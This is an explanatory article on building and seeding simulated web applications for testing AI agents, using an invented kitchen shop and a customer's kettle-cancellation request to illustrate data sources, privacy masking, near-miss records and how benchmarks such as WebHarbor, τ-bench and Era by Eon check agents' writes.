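# Seeding realistic data into simulated web applications for testing AI agents, and checking the writes

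## What is a seeded web application, and why test agents in one?

A simulated web application is a working website that a tester runs and controls, in place of a live service such as an online shop, a bank or a mail provider. It has pages, forms and a login, and it stores what its users do. Researchers and AI companies use these replicas to test agents, which are language models that act through a browser, code or tool calls to complete a task. For example, an agent asked to return a parcel opens the shop's site, reads the page, clicks and types until it has started the return, and then reports back.

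Before the test begins, the tester fills the application with seed data, which are invented or copied records of the kind the site would normally hold, such as customers, orders and messages. The application's state is everything it holds at one moment, including its database rows, uploaded files, login sessions and anything the site has stored in the browser. The agent's actions change that state. When the agent stops, a verifier (a program or a judge) decides whether the run succeeded, often by examining the final state. A reset then returns the application to its seeded state for the next run.

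The software behind the pages is often quite small. *SentinelBench* (2026), a set of ten replicas for testing agents on long monitoring jobs, builds each site from a front end that draws the pages, a back end that handles requests, and a lightweight SQLite database. Its documentation calls the result a "convincing facade" and warns against mistaking it for a production site. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a whole computer, each self-hosted site has a page where task authors can read the state as a text file, edit it, save a new version or reset it. Some designs have no server database. *REAL* (Garg, VanWeelden and colleagues, 2025) keeps the state of its eleven replicas in the browser's storage, which makes it very easy to clear. *WebPageBench* (2026) also keeps baskets and logins in the browser, but this means it cannot express a task that spans two browser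 sessions.

### A small shop and its database

Most of the technical questions about seeding are easier to follow with an example, such as an invented shop that sells kitchen goods. The shop's database has four tables. A table is a grid in which each row records one thing and each column records one fact about it.

| Table | What one row records | Columns | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| customers | a person with an account | customer_id, name, email, address | 40 |
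| products | an article for sale | product_id, name, price, stock | 25 |
| orders | one purchase | order_id, customer_id, status, placed_at, shipped_at, delivered_at | 200 |
| order_items | one line of an order | item_id, order_id, product_id, quantity, unit_price | 380 |

The first column of each table is its primary key, which has a different value in every row, so only one order has the number 187. A foreign key is a column that holds the primary key of a row in another table. If order 187 has 17 in its customer_id column, it belongs to customer 17. The shop numbers its customers from 1 to 40, so a database that enforces foreign keys rejects an order for customer 41. The row for order 187 doesn't include the name of the product the customer bought, a kettle. A program finds it by looking up the rows of order_items with order_id 187 and following their product_id to the products table.

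A write is any operation that inserts, changes or deletes stored data, and one event in the shop usually takes several. Placing an order adds a row to orders and at least one row to order_items, then lowers the stock of each product ordered. If the last step fails after the others succeed, the database records the sale of a kettle but still counts it as in stock. A transaction prevents this by grouping the writes so that either all of them take effect or none do.

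Two common ways to write data without using the web pages are SQL and an application programming interface, or API. SQL is a language for giving commands directly to the database. The command `UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled' WHERE order_id = 187` marks that order as cancelled even if the parcel left the warehouse yesterday, unless the database's designer has added a rule against that. An API is a set of named requests that the application accepts from other programs. The shop might offer one called cancel_order. Its code checks who sent the request and whether the parcel has left, and only if the cancellation is allowed does it run the SQL that cancels the order and returns the kettle to stock.

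Tested agents usually reach the database only through an API. In *VAmoS Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents on a card-operations service, each simulated phone call gets its own seeded database, and the agent calls five tools that run the SQL. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) also hides the database from the agent, which can read and write only through tools. The code enforces some of the rules, such as by returning an error when a payment method is missing from the user's profile. Other rules, such as the airline's baggage allowances, exist only in a written policy. The agent enters the number of bags to charge for, and no code corrects a wrong number.

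### Why an empty shop tests little

Customer 17 is Joan Pelling. She has logged in, and she gives the agent this task: "cancel my kettle order that has not shipped".

In an empty shop the task makes no sense, because there is no order to cancel. Adding one customer with one order helps less than it might seem to. The agent can now pass by pressing the only Cancel button on the site, without having read what the order contains or whether it has shipped. Each part of Joan's sentence tests something only if the data offer a way to get it wrong, and so the seeded shop needs orders like these among its 200:

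| Order | Customer | Contents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 187 | Joan Pelling (17) | kettle | pending |
| 112 | Joan Pelling (17) | kettle | delivered |
| 191 | Joan Pelling (17) | toaster | pending |
| 164 | another customer (23) | kettle | pending |

Order 187 is the right one. The other three are near misses, meaning that each meets all but one of the task's conditions. Order 164 matters mainly when the agent works through an API or an administrator's screen, since the ordinary shop pages would show Joan only her own purchases. After a correct run, order 187 is cancelled, the stock of kettles has gone up by one, and everything else in the database is unchanged.

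The retail half of τ-bench is a close published counterpart, with 115 tasks and a database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. Customers can cancel or modify a pending order but can only return or exchange a delivered one. Yao and colleagues compare the database at the end of each conversation with the one outcome that the rules and the customer's wishes allow. They needed repeated trial runs to narrow each task to a single allowed outcome, because a customer who had not settled on a payment method, for example, could end up with different results from one run to the next.

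Agents need a user's history to answer questions as much as to take actions. In *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), one task in a simulated shop is to find when the user last bought shampoo, which is impossible unless the account's past purchases include shampoo. *MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes computer-use benchmarks for running against "empty desktops, generic application states, and minimally seeded databases". It argues that an agent that can order a delivery but cannot work out which restaurant the user orders from every Friday has not shown that it can be a personal assistant.

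### The trouble with live sites

The obvious alternative to a replica is to test the agent on real websites, as two benchmarks do. WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 live websites. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) found WebVoyager too easy, so in *An Illusion of Progress?* they introduced Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Live testing avoids the question of whether a replica resembles the real web.

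Live websites lack stability. In experiments reported in *WebHarbor* (2026), bot detection blocked about 38% of Online-Mind2Web tasks, and changes to the websites had made 22% of WebVoyager tasks outdated. WebHarbor is itself a suite of replicas, so its makers have an interest in these numbers. Still, the 38% is striking because Xue and colleagues had already left out sites with strong bot protection when they built Online-Mind2Web. They also sampled 650 tasks from an older dataset and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions.

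Other teams lost a smaller share of their tasks. *FocusMem* (2026) removed 34 of the 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks and 45 of the 643 WebVoyager tasks because of unreachable sites, login walls, geographic blocks and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep programs out). For *RMSWeb* (2026), researchers moved the dates in WebVoyager's flight and hotel tasks forward but still dropped 55 tasks they could not repair. On another live benchmark, *WebFovea* (2026) counted 16 tasks out of 100 whose sites were unreachable from its network and 13 whose reference answers no longer matched the site or used a different definition. The share lost evidently depends on the network, the date and how much repair the testers are willing to do, so 38% should not be treated as a constant.

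Even the smaller losses distort results, because a run that fails on a blocked page looks like a weakness of the agent. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark that tests merchants' sites instead of agents, likewise notes that when a run on a live site fails, the agent's shortcomings are hard to separate from the site's restrictions and gaps in its information. Removing the bad tasks is sensible, but it leaves one team reporting a WebVoyager score on 598 tasks and another on 588, so the scores come from tests that are not quite the same.

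Live tests also rarely go behind a login, and most of their tasks involve finding information. *WebHarbor* compared three agents on the 139 Online-Mind2Web tasks that had run validly for all of them, and 128 of those tasks were information retrieval. In *WebHarbor*'s own suite of 3,518 tasks, by contrast, 31.8% require the agent to log in and 35.6% change stored data. Joan's request does both, so it is an everyday errand of the kind live benchmarks mostly leave out.

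On a live shop, somebody would have to buy a kettle before every run, and an agent that picked the wrong order would cancel a real purchase. Garg and colleagues raise the same concern about payments and other changes agents make. They add that a tester cannot make a production site show an out-of-stock item, a slow connection or a server error on demand, all of which are settings in a replica.

### A short history of self-hosted benchmarks

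The scores in this paragraph are historical, and the older ones don't show what agents can do now. Before 2023, simulated sites for agents were mostly simple exercises or, in the case of WebShop, a single store. Zhou and colleagues then assembled WebArena from open-source software, with data sampled from real counterparts: a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site, a content manager, a map and a copy of Wikipedia. Their best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the 812 tasks, while people completed 78.24% of a sample. In 2025, REAL offered eleven replicas with fixed data and dates and the user already logged in, and the best model reached 41%. In 2026, coding agents took over much of the work of building these sites. *WebHarbor* counts 13 environments in the released version of WebArena-Infinity, 29 in AutoWebWorld's and 98 in CUA-Gym's, all three of them generated suites. WebHarbor has 153, which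 coding agents wrote and human reviewers audited over about five months. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working through the graphical interface, passed 86.7% of WebHarbor's test tasks, as judged by scripted checks. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) aimed for variety, with 20 applications that return to their seeded data before each of 300 human-validated tasks. Its best agents, one running GPT 6.1 Sol and one running Claude Opus 5.5, both scored 62.3%.

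### What replicas give up

The number of sites no longer distinguishes replicas from live benchmarks very well (153 against 136), but the breadth of each site still does. Nobody can rebuild all of Amazon, so WebHarbor reconstructs the pages and records its tasks need, and replaces interactive maps and real-time tickers with approximations or static stand-ins. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), which defends live testing, objects that simulated sites have limited designs and a narrow range of interactions, and doubts that agents trained and tested on them will cope elsewhere. *WebPageBench* lists what its own mock sites leave out: anti-bot defences, real payment systems and content that drifts. Some of these omissions are deliberate, since CAPTCHAs would get in the way of testing whether an agent can cancel the right order. But an agent on the open web will encounter CAPTCHAs, and a score from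 a replica without them doesn't measure how well it will handle them.

The other loss is the untidiness of real accounts, though the better replicas have improved a good deal on this. Jang and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks gave up any personal history to gain reproducibility. Their benchmark simulates the computer of one fictional man, Michael Scott from the television comedy *The Office*, with 17 web applications, 226 database tables and roughly 42,000 rows of data. His trip to Philadelphia appears as a lodging booking, two card charges, a calendar entry, boarding passes, three emails and some chat messages. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of six models tested, fully solved 55.4% of the 184 tasks, but only 36% of those that involved seven or more applications. *Back to Basics* (2026) connects its 65 offline sites in a similar way. They share one invented city and one invented company,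 receipts from other sites arrive in the webmail, and payments show up at the bank.

These histories are large and unusually coherent. For Michael Scott, one program writes all the records from a single description of him so that they agree with each other. A real customer's account isn't generated this way, and it may include a calendar entry for a trip she cancelled by phone, two spellings of her address, and no record of a return for a kettle she sent back.

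## Where do the records come from?

The kitchen shop needs 645 rows before anyone can test an agent in it. Testers get such rows from four sources and often use more than one.

| Source | How it would fill the shop | Main cost | Typical defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied content | take product names, prices and photos from a real shop | human review, licences | parts that don't match, no private accounts |
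| Masked production data | export a real shop's database and disguise the customers | privacy protection | traces of identity, lost errors and relationships |
| Rule-based generator | write a program that draws every value from a list or range | programming time | visible patterns |
| Language model | describe the shop and have a model write the rows | model fees, repairs | narrow or thin content, rows the database rejects |

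### Copying a real site

In *WebHarbor*, a coding agent opens the real site in a browser and records its pages, links and controls. It then builds the replica, using images from the site or similar ones from public sources. If a task fails because the replica has too little content, the agent adds records, resets the replica and runs the task again.

The copied pieces don't always fit together. In a pilot on 26 sites, 13 had visual or asset defects, such as pictures that did not match their descriptions. Coding agents often overlooked these defects, so people had to find them. On average, each site went through two or three rounds of human review at one to two hours a round. For 153 sites, that is roughly 300 to 900 hours of volunteers' time, though the reviewers also checked the sites' functions and tasks. Jang and colleagues automated part of this work. Their replicas show real product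 photographs from Wikimedia and Wikipedia, and a vision-language model compared each photograph with its title.

Using public datasets avoids having to copy records from real sites, but the datasets come with licences. *Back to Basics* fills 21 of its 65 sites from such datasets. Several of the licences require attribution or sharing under the same terms, and some allow research use only, so a company may not be free to test a commercial product on those datasets.

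Copying also works only for pages that are visible without logging in. Anyone can copy a shop's catalogue, but Joan's request depends on her orders and address, which must come from the shop's owner or be invented.

### Masking the owner's data

The owner of a live shop already has real account histories, errors included, but they are confidential, and the usual substitutes are poor. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) notes that vendors' trial accounts contain little data and no history, and that hand-built test systems cover only one or two applications.

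Masking is a compromise in which a program removes or replaces the values that identify a person before the data reach the testers. For example, it changes the name Joan Pelling to Customer A, replaces her email address with a random string, and deletes her street.

Masking a customer's name and address may still leave enough to identify her. If the masked table keeps her customer_id, 17, anyone with access to the live database can look up her name. Even if the program replaces that number, her orders may identify her. Suppose Joan is the only customer who bought a kettle and a toaster in the same week, and she reviewed both under her own name. Someone who has read the reviews can pick out her account and see everything else she bought. A program that masks only the name and address columns would also miss personal details in free text, such as the delivery note "leave it with my sister Ruth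 at number 9".

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the purposes for which companies can use personal data, but it does not cover data that are truly anonymous. Salesforce's *eVerse*, the company's account of a generator it built to replace real data, overstates this when it says that privacy regulations like the GDPR prohibit testing agents on production data. Masking a customer's name does not settle the legal question, though, because rows that someone can still trace back to that customer are not anonymous.

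Masking can also remove what makes the data useful. One crude method shuffles each column separately. Gruenbaum and colleagues point out that this preserves the distribution of every column but destroys every relationship between columns. The shop would still have the right number of pending orders and the right delivery dates, but some pending orders would now have a delivery date.

Salesforce warns that masked data lack the complexity and volume of the original, and so may make an agent look better than it is. For example, the live shop might have two accounts for Joan under different spellings of her name. If masking gives each account a different invented name, they no longer seem to belong to the same person, and the agent never has to work out which one holds the kettle order. Gruenbaum and colleagues also cite earlier research in which inconsistent and dirty values caused much of the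 difficulty of answering questions from real databases. However, Salesforce gives no measurement of the effect, and masking could also make an agent look worse than it is. If it produced a pending order with a delivery date, for instance, the contradiction might make a capable agent fail.

A tester who samples 200 orders from a large shop must also take the customers, products and order lines that belong to them, or the foreign keys will point to missing records. A random sample also misses most rare cases. A problem that affects one order in 5,000 has only about a 4% chance of turning up in a sample of that size.

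A tester can also train a statistical model on the real records and use it to generate new ones. This method, too, loses many rare values. Gruenbaum and colleagues cite TabQueryBench, an evaluation in which the best generators recovered only about 40% of them. They also cite work that found that such models reproduce child tables, such as order_items, less well than parent tables.

### Writing rules, or asking a model

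A rule-based generator creates records without real customer data. A programmer writes a rule for filling each column, such as drawing a name from a list or a price from a range. The program also takes a random seed (a different sense of the word from "seed data"), which is a number that fixes its random draws so that it produces the same rows every time. *Back to Basics* uses fixed seeds for the synthetic data on its other 44 sites. Once the program is written, generating more rows takes almost no extra work.

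Records generated by simple rules have patterns that a reader can spot. Gruenbaum and colleagues describe generators that run out of surnames and produce Dunn, Dunn2 and Dunn3, timestamps that advance in equal steps, and parent records that all have the same number of children. With the last pattern, each of the kitchen shop's 40 customers would have placed exactly five orders.

A language model can write a believable complaint about a kettle without a programmer planning for one, but its output tends to be repetitive. *Weblica* (2026) used the coding agent Claude Code to generate thousands of training sites, and had to sample a category and a visual style for each one because otherwise they converged on a narrow range of looks and content. Models also make plain mistakes, such as naming a column that doesn't exist.

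### Agent World Model starts from the tasks

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, used GPT-5 to generate 1,000 applications for training agents. They call their pipeline Agent World Model. Its agents have no web pages to click through and reach each application's database through tools. The pipeline works in this order:

1. The model expands 100 popular domain names into 1,000 descriptions of applications. Filters remove near-duplicates and sites such as news outlets, where the content itself is the product and is hard to fake.
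2. For each application, the model writes ten tasks that an agent can complete through an API. Each task includes all the details it needs and assumes that the user has already logged in.
3. From the tasks, the model works out the schema, which is the definition of the tables and their columns. A task about cancelling an order implies an orders table with a status column. The instructions allow only tables and columns that the tasks need.
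4. The model considers what must already be true for each task to be possible, and writes INSERT statements that add the necessary rows. If a task updates a product's inventory, for example, there must be a product with some stock.
5. The model then writes the tools, followed by code that compares the database before and after a run.

For Joan's request, step 4 might produce `INSERT INTO orders (order_id, customer_id, status) VALUES (187, 1, 'pending');`. Joan is customer 1 because the pipeline always gives the logged-in user that number.

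The prompt for step 4 contains nearly 40 numbered rules. Many of them prevent statements that the database would reject. The model must list the columns in every statement, supply one value for each, use only tables in the schema, and insert a customer before any order that refers to that customer. Other rules concern the content of the records. Most user-owned records should belong to user 1. A search task needs both matching and non-matching records, a list should have at least five to ten entries, and a deletion task needs a record that the agent can safely delete.

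The pipeline runs the statements in an isolated environment. If some fail, a separate call to the model summarizes the errors, and the summary goes into the prompt for another attempt, with up to five retries. The pipeline accepts the data if fewer than 10% of the INSERT statements fail. If no attempt meets that threshold, it keeps the best one and continues.

Wang and colleagues report a success rate of 88.2% for this step, with an average of 1.12 attempts. They describe their success rates as first-attempt rates in one place and as including repairs in another. The average fits a first-attempt rate, because it would be 1.12 if 88.2% of the databases passed on the first try and the rest on the second. The rate also depends on the model. In a comparison on 100 applications, Claude 4.5 Sonnet reached 100% and the open model Qwen3.5 reached 97%.

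The whole pipeline costs $57.09 per 100 applications, $13.75 of which is for the records. That total works out to about 57 cents per application, whereas a WebHarbor site takes several hours of human review.

But a database can be accepted with records missing. The average application has 129 records, so with one statement per record, a dozen could be missing. If order 187 is among them, Joan's task is impossible. Wang and colleagues had two language models review 100 finished applications. One found bugs in 74% of the applications and judged 14.0% of the tasks to be blocked, and the other found bugs in 83% and judged 11.5% to be blocked. Many of the bugs were in how the tools handled unusual input, so these figures don't measure how often the data was at fault, but they do show that some tasks can be impossible even when records are written for every task.

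### Records that no task needs

Starting from the tasks keeps the databases small. Agent World Model's databases average 129 records across 18.5 tables, or about seven rows per table. The kitchen shop has about 160 rows per table, and Jang and colleagues' simulated computer has about 186.

Suppose the ten tasks for the shop concern only orders and deliveries. The schema will have no tables for gift cards, warranties or product reviews, because no task mentions them. An agent that misreads Joan's request and tries to file a warranty claim will find no tool for it and stop, whereas in a real shop it might have filed the claim. The test therefore allows fewer wrong actions than the real service does. If a tester later adds an eleventh task, it may also need tables that the model never created.

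The rules reduce the problem somewhat by requiring records that don't match a search. Thin data can still be useful for training, which was Wang and colleagues' purpose. After training on 526 of the applications, an agent based on an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 53.83 to 65.94 on BFCLv3, a separate test of tool use. Missing records matter more when the goal is to measure what an agent might do wrong.

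### ASPERA builds a state for each request

*ASPERA* (Coca, Gaynor and colleagues, 2025) fits the data to the task even more closely. It simulates a company with staff, calendars and meeting rooms, and its benchmark has 250 requests to an office assistant, each with its own program that sets up the state. If the request is to cancel lunch with Jill, the program has to create an employee called Jill and some meetings with her.

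GPT-4o drafts this program from the request and a reference program that carries it out. The draft uses the tested assistant's functions and some extra tools for building a state. One of these extra tools takes a list of employees and their teams and works out who reports to whom. The prompt also includes an instruction not to create anything the assistant is supposed to create, since that would complete the task before the test began.

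This method works well for conditional requests, such as "cancel the second meeting with Alice tomorrow if she declined". Coca and colleagues give such a request more than one starting state so that they can test each branch. For Joan's request, the kettle could still be in the warehouse in one state and have just left in another. The agent should cancel the order in the first state and tell her it is too late in the second. A fixed database would test only one of these cases for the same order.

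This approach takes a lot of code and supervision. The setup programs come to 13,000 lines, or about 52 per request. Coca and colleagues used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which did not reliably produce suitable data unsupervised, so the lead author ran the tasks and corrected the output. They expect better models to need less supervision.

### Salesforce starts from the schema

Salesforce's Org Data Generator creates records from a schema and a description of the company, both supplied by the user. The user can also add internal documents, from which the generator takes product names and policies. It does not need a list of tasks.

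The generator first checks that no tables depend on each other in a circle, then sorts them so that parents come before children. Language models write the records in that order. Every record in some parent tables needs a child. For example, each product must have an entry in each price book, so a shop with 25 products and two price books needs 50 entries. When only some parent records need a child, as with customers who have filed complaints, the generator samples from the parent records.

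The generator uses latent variables, hidden facts that influence several tables, to make records in different tables agree. In a healthcare database, the severity of a patient's illness could affect their visits, insurance claims and choice of doctor. Code then compares each record with its parent and more distant ancestor records.

Salesforce says its own teams reviewed the data and found that it "generally met expectations", which is weak evidence because the company is describing its own product. It also reports that an agent's accuracy in one generated organisation rose from nearly 35% to about 70% after engineers fixed faults that the test had exposed. This suggests that the data can reveal badly configured agents, but it doesn't show that the data resembles a customer's, because Salesforce gives no score for the improved agent on real records.

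### Era by Eon starts from the company

Gruenbaum and colleagues, who work for the software company Eon, generate most of their data before they have any questions, so most of the records, unlike those in Agent World Model, would exist even if no question needed them. Their generator takes an industry, a company size, a business model, a list of applications and a random seed. It first creates the staff, including former employees who still own old records, then the customers, and then the deals, calls, support tickets and documents that connect customers with staff. The benchmark includes simulators of 66 products, such as Salesforce and Slack, and each holds the part of the company's data that the real product would.

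The questions come from templates written in code, each of which pairs a wording with a calculation. For the kitchen shop, a template might ask how many pending orders contain a kettle and count them with a query. If a designer expects two such orders but the generator happens to create a third, an answer key written in advance would be wrong. The program would still give the correct answer, three, because it counts the rows in the finished tables. If the records change, running the program again updates the answer.

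The calculation can still be wrong. If the programmer forgets to filter out cancelled orders, the result will match the data but won't answer the question. In Gruenbaum and colleagues' comparison of nine models, none correctly answered a question about the median time taken to resolve a support ticket. The question may be difficult, since the models also did badly on others that required going through many records, but a faulty answer key would also produce zero correct answers.

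A question may also have a correct answer that an agent cannot work out. One early question matched recorded calls to customers through an internal identifier that the simulated products did not show. The program could calculate the answer but an agent could not, because the email address was the only detail visible in both products. Gruenbaum and colleagues found this problem by reading the facts back through the tools that agents use. They also exclude questions with tied answers when the wording implies that there is only one. Even with these checks, an agent that ignores one of a question's conditions may still get the right number, unless the data include records that fail only that condition.

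Era by Eon starts from questions for one part of its data, the fictional company's internal databases. An author writes a list of business questions, and a language model designs tables that could answer them. Ordinary code then fills the tables, copying shared customers and employees from the existing company, and calculates the answers last. The model designs the tables only once. According to *Generating a Consistent Enterprise* (2026), which describes this kind of generation, a second run can produce a different schema even with the same questions and random seed. Era's makers therefore save the accepted design so that the same seed always reproduces the same rows.

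The benchmark's simulated products are read-only. An agent could tell Joan which of her orders are pending, but testing whether it can cancel the right one requires a different environment.

A company generated by rules can also look artificial, even if its answers are exact. Gruenbaum and colleagues scored their first version on how closely it matched reference statistics, and it averaged 61.8 out of 100 across 23 companies. A separate detector for signs of artificial data, such as numbered surnames, flagged 55.2% of the records. After five rounds of revision, the average was 97.0 and the detector flagged nothing. The improvement is real, but the scores overstate it because the developers used the same two measures to decide what to fix. They also tested each change on a random seed that they had kept out of development. Most of the reference statistics come from Eon's own operational data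 or published sources, and some are estimates. The text in the records still comes from fill-in templates, and Gruenbaum and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot match the variety and mistakes of human writing.

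## What makes seeded records believable without giving the answer away?

A generator can fill the kitchen shop with 645 valid rows that still make a poor test. The records may contradict each other, leaving no clearly right answer, or they may make the right answer so obvious that the agent barely needs to read the request. Fixing one problem can make the other worse, because the records that make a task demanding are often rare in real accounts.

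### Four properties of believable records

The details in a seeded record must agree with each other. Suppose a shop's specification table gives a kettle's capacity as 1.7 litres, but the description below it says 1.5. An agent that looks for a 1.7-litre kettle and reads only the description will reject the right product because of an error in the data. Such contradictions easily arise when a tester makes a task harder by changing the number in one column and forgets to update the text. *WebHarbor* instructs its coding agents to treat the structured specification as correct and to regenerate every description, tag and availability label that depends on it. Pictures must match the records too. *WebHarbor* reports that the Amazon replica from CUA-Gym, one of the generated suites, showed generic scenery where the product photographs should be.

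The most obvious timing error is an order delivered before anyone placed it. A subtler one is that unchanged records can become less believable as time passes. If Joan's kettle order is dated 2 June and the site uses the real clock, by December the order will have been pending for six months, and a request about "last week's order" will no longer match anything. *WebHarbor*'s instructions therefore call for a fixed reference date whenever a task depends on relative dates.

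**Quantity and variety.** A shop that sells one kettle and 24 unrelated products has consistent data, but anyone searching for a kettle has only one option. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) generates test sites with tens to hundreds of products and acknowledges that a real shop may have millions. *WebHarbor* aims for roughly 50 to 200 main records per site, in 5 to 15 categories, with several reviews for popular items.

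*Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026) treats the amount of seeded data as an adjustable setting. For each task, a language model first writes the minimum data that make the task possible, a median of 59 rows. It then adds batches of distractors, which are records that the task doesn't need. Szot and colleagues found that richer databases helped more as the amount of training data grew. This result is about how well models learn, so it doesn't establish how many distractors a fair evaluation needs.

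An account looks unused if it contains only the order that the task concerns. *WebHarbor*'s instructions call for four standard users on each site, with saved items, baskets, earlier orders, addresses, payment methods or messages, depending on what the site does. Some tasks rely on this history. On the replica of Thumbtack, a site for hiring tradespeople, one user has a finished house-cleaning job that she never reviewed, and the agent has to find it and write the review. The accounts still look artificial because their email addresses end in test.com and the usual password contains the word "Test".

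### How data give the answer away

A search can give the answer away even in an account with many orders. If Joan has bought only one kettle, searching for "kettle" returns just the right order. A heading such as "Orders you can still cancel (1)" would identify the order without a search. Sorting can also give the answer away. If the list shows the newest orders first and the right order is the newest, an agent that always clicks the top entry passes.

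Let C be the set of conditions in a request. For any group P of those conditions, let Ans(P) be the set of records that meet every condition in P. When a task has one right answer, Ans(C) contains only that record. *FORT-Searcher* (2026), which applies this notation to search tasks, ties a task's real difficulty to the route that takes the least effort to identify the answer. If some smaller group P already leaves only the right record, the agent can ignore the other conditions. In the account with one kettle, "Joan's" and "kettle" are enough to identify the record, so "not shipped" goes untested.

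Seeding one near miss for each condition in the request ensures that only the full set of conditions singles out the answer. A record that fails only condition c meets all the others, so dropping c leaves at least two candidates, that record and the answer. Dropping more conditions can only add candidates.

Deciding how many hints to remove is harder, because real shops contain many. They print colours and sizes in product names, show counts beside their menus and try to put the most relevant item first. A replica without any of these is harder to use than the site it imitates. *WebHarbor* makes an exception for names, which may keep a value such as a size if the real site uses it to identify the product. Yuan and colleagues require that a generated site not hint at the task, but in their example, a wedding-venue task, the search page lists the right venue first, above four others.

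That order does little harm, because the user has already named the venue. The hard part is choosing the date. The user wants one of the two cheaper price bands, white roses in peak bloom and preferably a Saturday. On the price calendar, those bands cover 15 to 31 May, and the roses peak from 13 to 19 May, so 16 May is the only suitable Saturday. The flower chart also has a line for lavender, which blooms all month. An agent that reads that line by mistake could book 30 May without noticing the error.

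### How WebHarbor builds and hardens a site

*WebHarbor* is a useful case because its makers published the instructions they gave to their coding agents. The work on each site has five stages:

1. The agent builds a working copy of the live site, with a database, accounts and images.
2. It writes 15 to 20 tasks that cover the site's main functions. At least two of them are deliberately ambiguous, so that the tested agent should ask the user which item is meant.
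3. It carries out every task in the browser and adds whatever is missing.
4. It removes leaked answers, adds near misses, widens the search results and corrects inconsistent fields. The instructions call this stage hardening.
5. It freezes the finished database as the seed and checks that a reset restores it.

Hardening sensibly comes after the tasks work, because an agent still trying to make a task possible has every reason to add only the record the task needs. To remove leaks, the coding agent runs the search a user would naturally type and inspects the results before opening any item. The instructions list many patterns to look for, including a snippet that contains the answer, a heading phrased like the question, a ready-made comparison table and a search so loose that it fills the page with correct items.

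The rules for the data are numerical:

- Each task keeps between one and three full matches, which are records that meet all its conditions.
- It has at least five near misses, each of which fails exactly one condition.
- Full matches make up no more than half of the results.
- Each natural search returns at least six items, drawn from several relevant subcategories.

These numbers set a low minimum difficulty. An agent that picks at random from six results is right a sixth of the time if one is a full match, and half the time if three are, which the rules also allow. With three full matches and five near misses in the results, the share of full matches would be only 37.5%, so the 50% limit matters only when some near misses don't appear in the search.

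More seriously, the rules don't require a near miss for every condition. A task to find a blue kettle under $40 could have five near misses, all of them blue kettles over $40. That satisfies the count, but if the target is the only kettle under $40, an agent can ignore the colour and still succeed.

Some evidence suggests that more options make a task harder. Yuan and colleagues graded tasks by the number of options an agent must weigh on a single page. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a 2025 model, solved 84.8% of the tasks at the easiest grade and 51.2% of those with six or more options. But tasks with more options also tended to need more steps and more reasoning, so the number of options can't explain the whole drop.

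The prompts are also not an exact record of what the suite contains, since the 153 finished sites have 3,518 tasks, or about 23 per site rather than the 15 to 20 requested. The pilot gives a better idea of what coding agents produce by themselves. Of its 26 sites, 13 had visual or asset defects and 14 had broken or shallow interactions, such as buttons that did nothing, so at least one site had both kinds of defect. An unresponsive button can spoil a test even when the data is realistic. If the Cancel button beside Joan's toaster order does nothing, an agent that tries to cancel the toaster gets a second chance that it would not get in the real shop.

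Each site goes through two or three rounds of human review to catch such defects. Reviewers compare the replica with the original site, carry out each task from start to finish and send the coding agents a list of repairs. The pilot numbers cover the agents' work before these corrections, so they don't measure the released suite's defect rate.

### Five near misses for Joan's kettle

Joan's request, "cancel my kettle order that has not shipped", has three conditions. The order must be hers, contain a kettle and not have shipped. The shop already has three near misses (orders 112, 164 and 191), and two more catch subtler mistakes.

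| Order | Customer | Contents | Status | Careless reading that it catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 187 | Joan Pelling (17) | kettle | pending | none: this is the right order |
| 112 | Joan Pelling (17) | kettle | delivered | takes any kettle order |
| 194 | Joan Pelling (17) | kettle | shipped | takes "not delivered yet" to mean "not shipped" |
| 191 | Joan Pelling (17) | toaster | pending | takes the newest order that can be cancelled |
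| 183 | Joan Pelling (17) | kettle descaler | pending | matches the word "kettle" and not the product |
| 164 | John Pelling (23) | kettle | pending | searches all customers by surname |

The order numbers matter as well. The shipped kettle, sent by express delivery, is order 194, so it appears above the right kettle, order 187, in a list with the newest orders first. If the shipped kettle were order 179, an agent could pick the right one by taking the first kettle in the list, without checking its status. With the numbers as they are, the first entry in Joan's list, the first kettle and the first pending order are all wrong choices.

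A tester can check this set by removing one condition at a time. *HybridResearcher* (2026), which generates research questions that draw on both documents and databases, automates a similar check. It replaces a condition in the database query with one that is always true, and rejects the case if the query still returns the same rows. In the shop, the tester would replace `status = 'pending'` with `1 = 1`, and the query should return orders 112 and 194 as well as 187. The questions in *HybridResearcher* have about 43 near misses each, compared with five in the shop.

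A near miss must also be clearly wrong. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark in which agents should take account of a user's known preferences, requires every planted distractor to fit the literal request but break a preference so plainly that no evaluator could reasonably accept it. If the user likes card games, chess is a good distractor, but Catan is a bad one because someone could argue that it involves cards. Similarly, a stovetop kettle would be a poor choice for order 183, since many people would call it a kettle. A kettle order that Joan has already cancelled would be worse, because it hasn't shipped either and so meets all three conditions as she worded them.

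The last rule in *VitaBench 2.0* is that the agent must be able to find the distractor by searching. The search tool ranks items by how closely their names and tags match the query, so a distractor without matching words might never appear in the results. For the same reason, order 164 matters only when the agent can see other customers' orders.

The five near misses can give away the right answer. In the table, Joan is the customer in five of the six orders, a kettle is the product in four, and four are pending. The right order has the most common value in every column, so an agent could pick it out without reading the request. This happens because each near miss copies the right order in all respects but one. Adding ordinary, unrelated orders hides the pattern, as does using the same account for several tasks with different answers.

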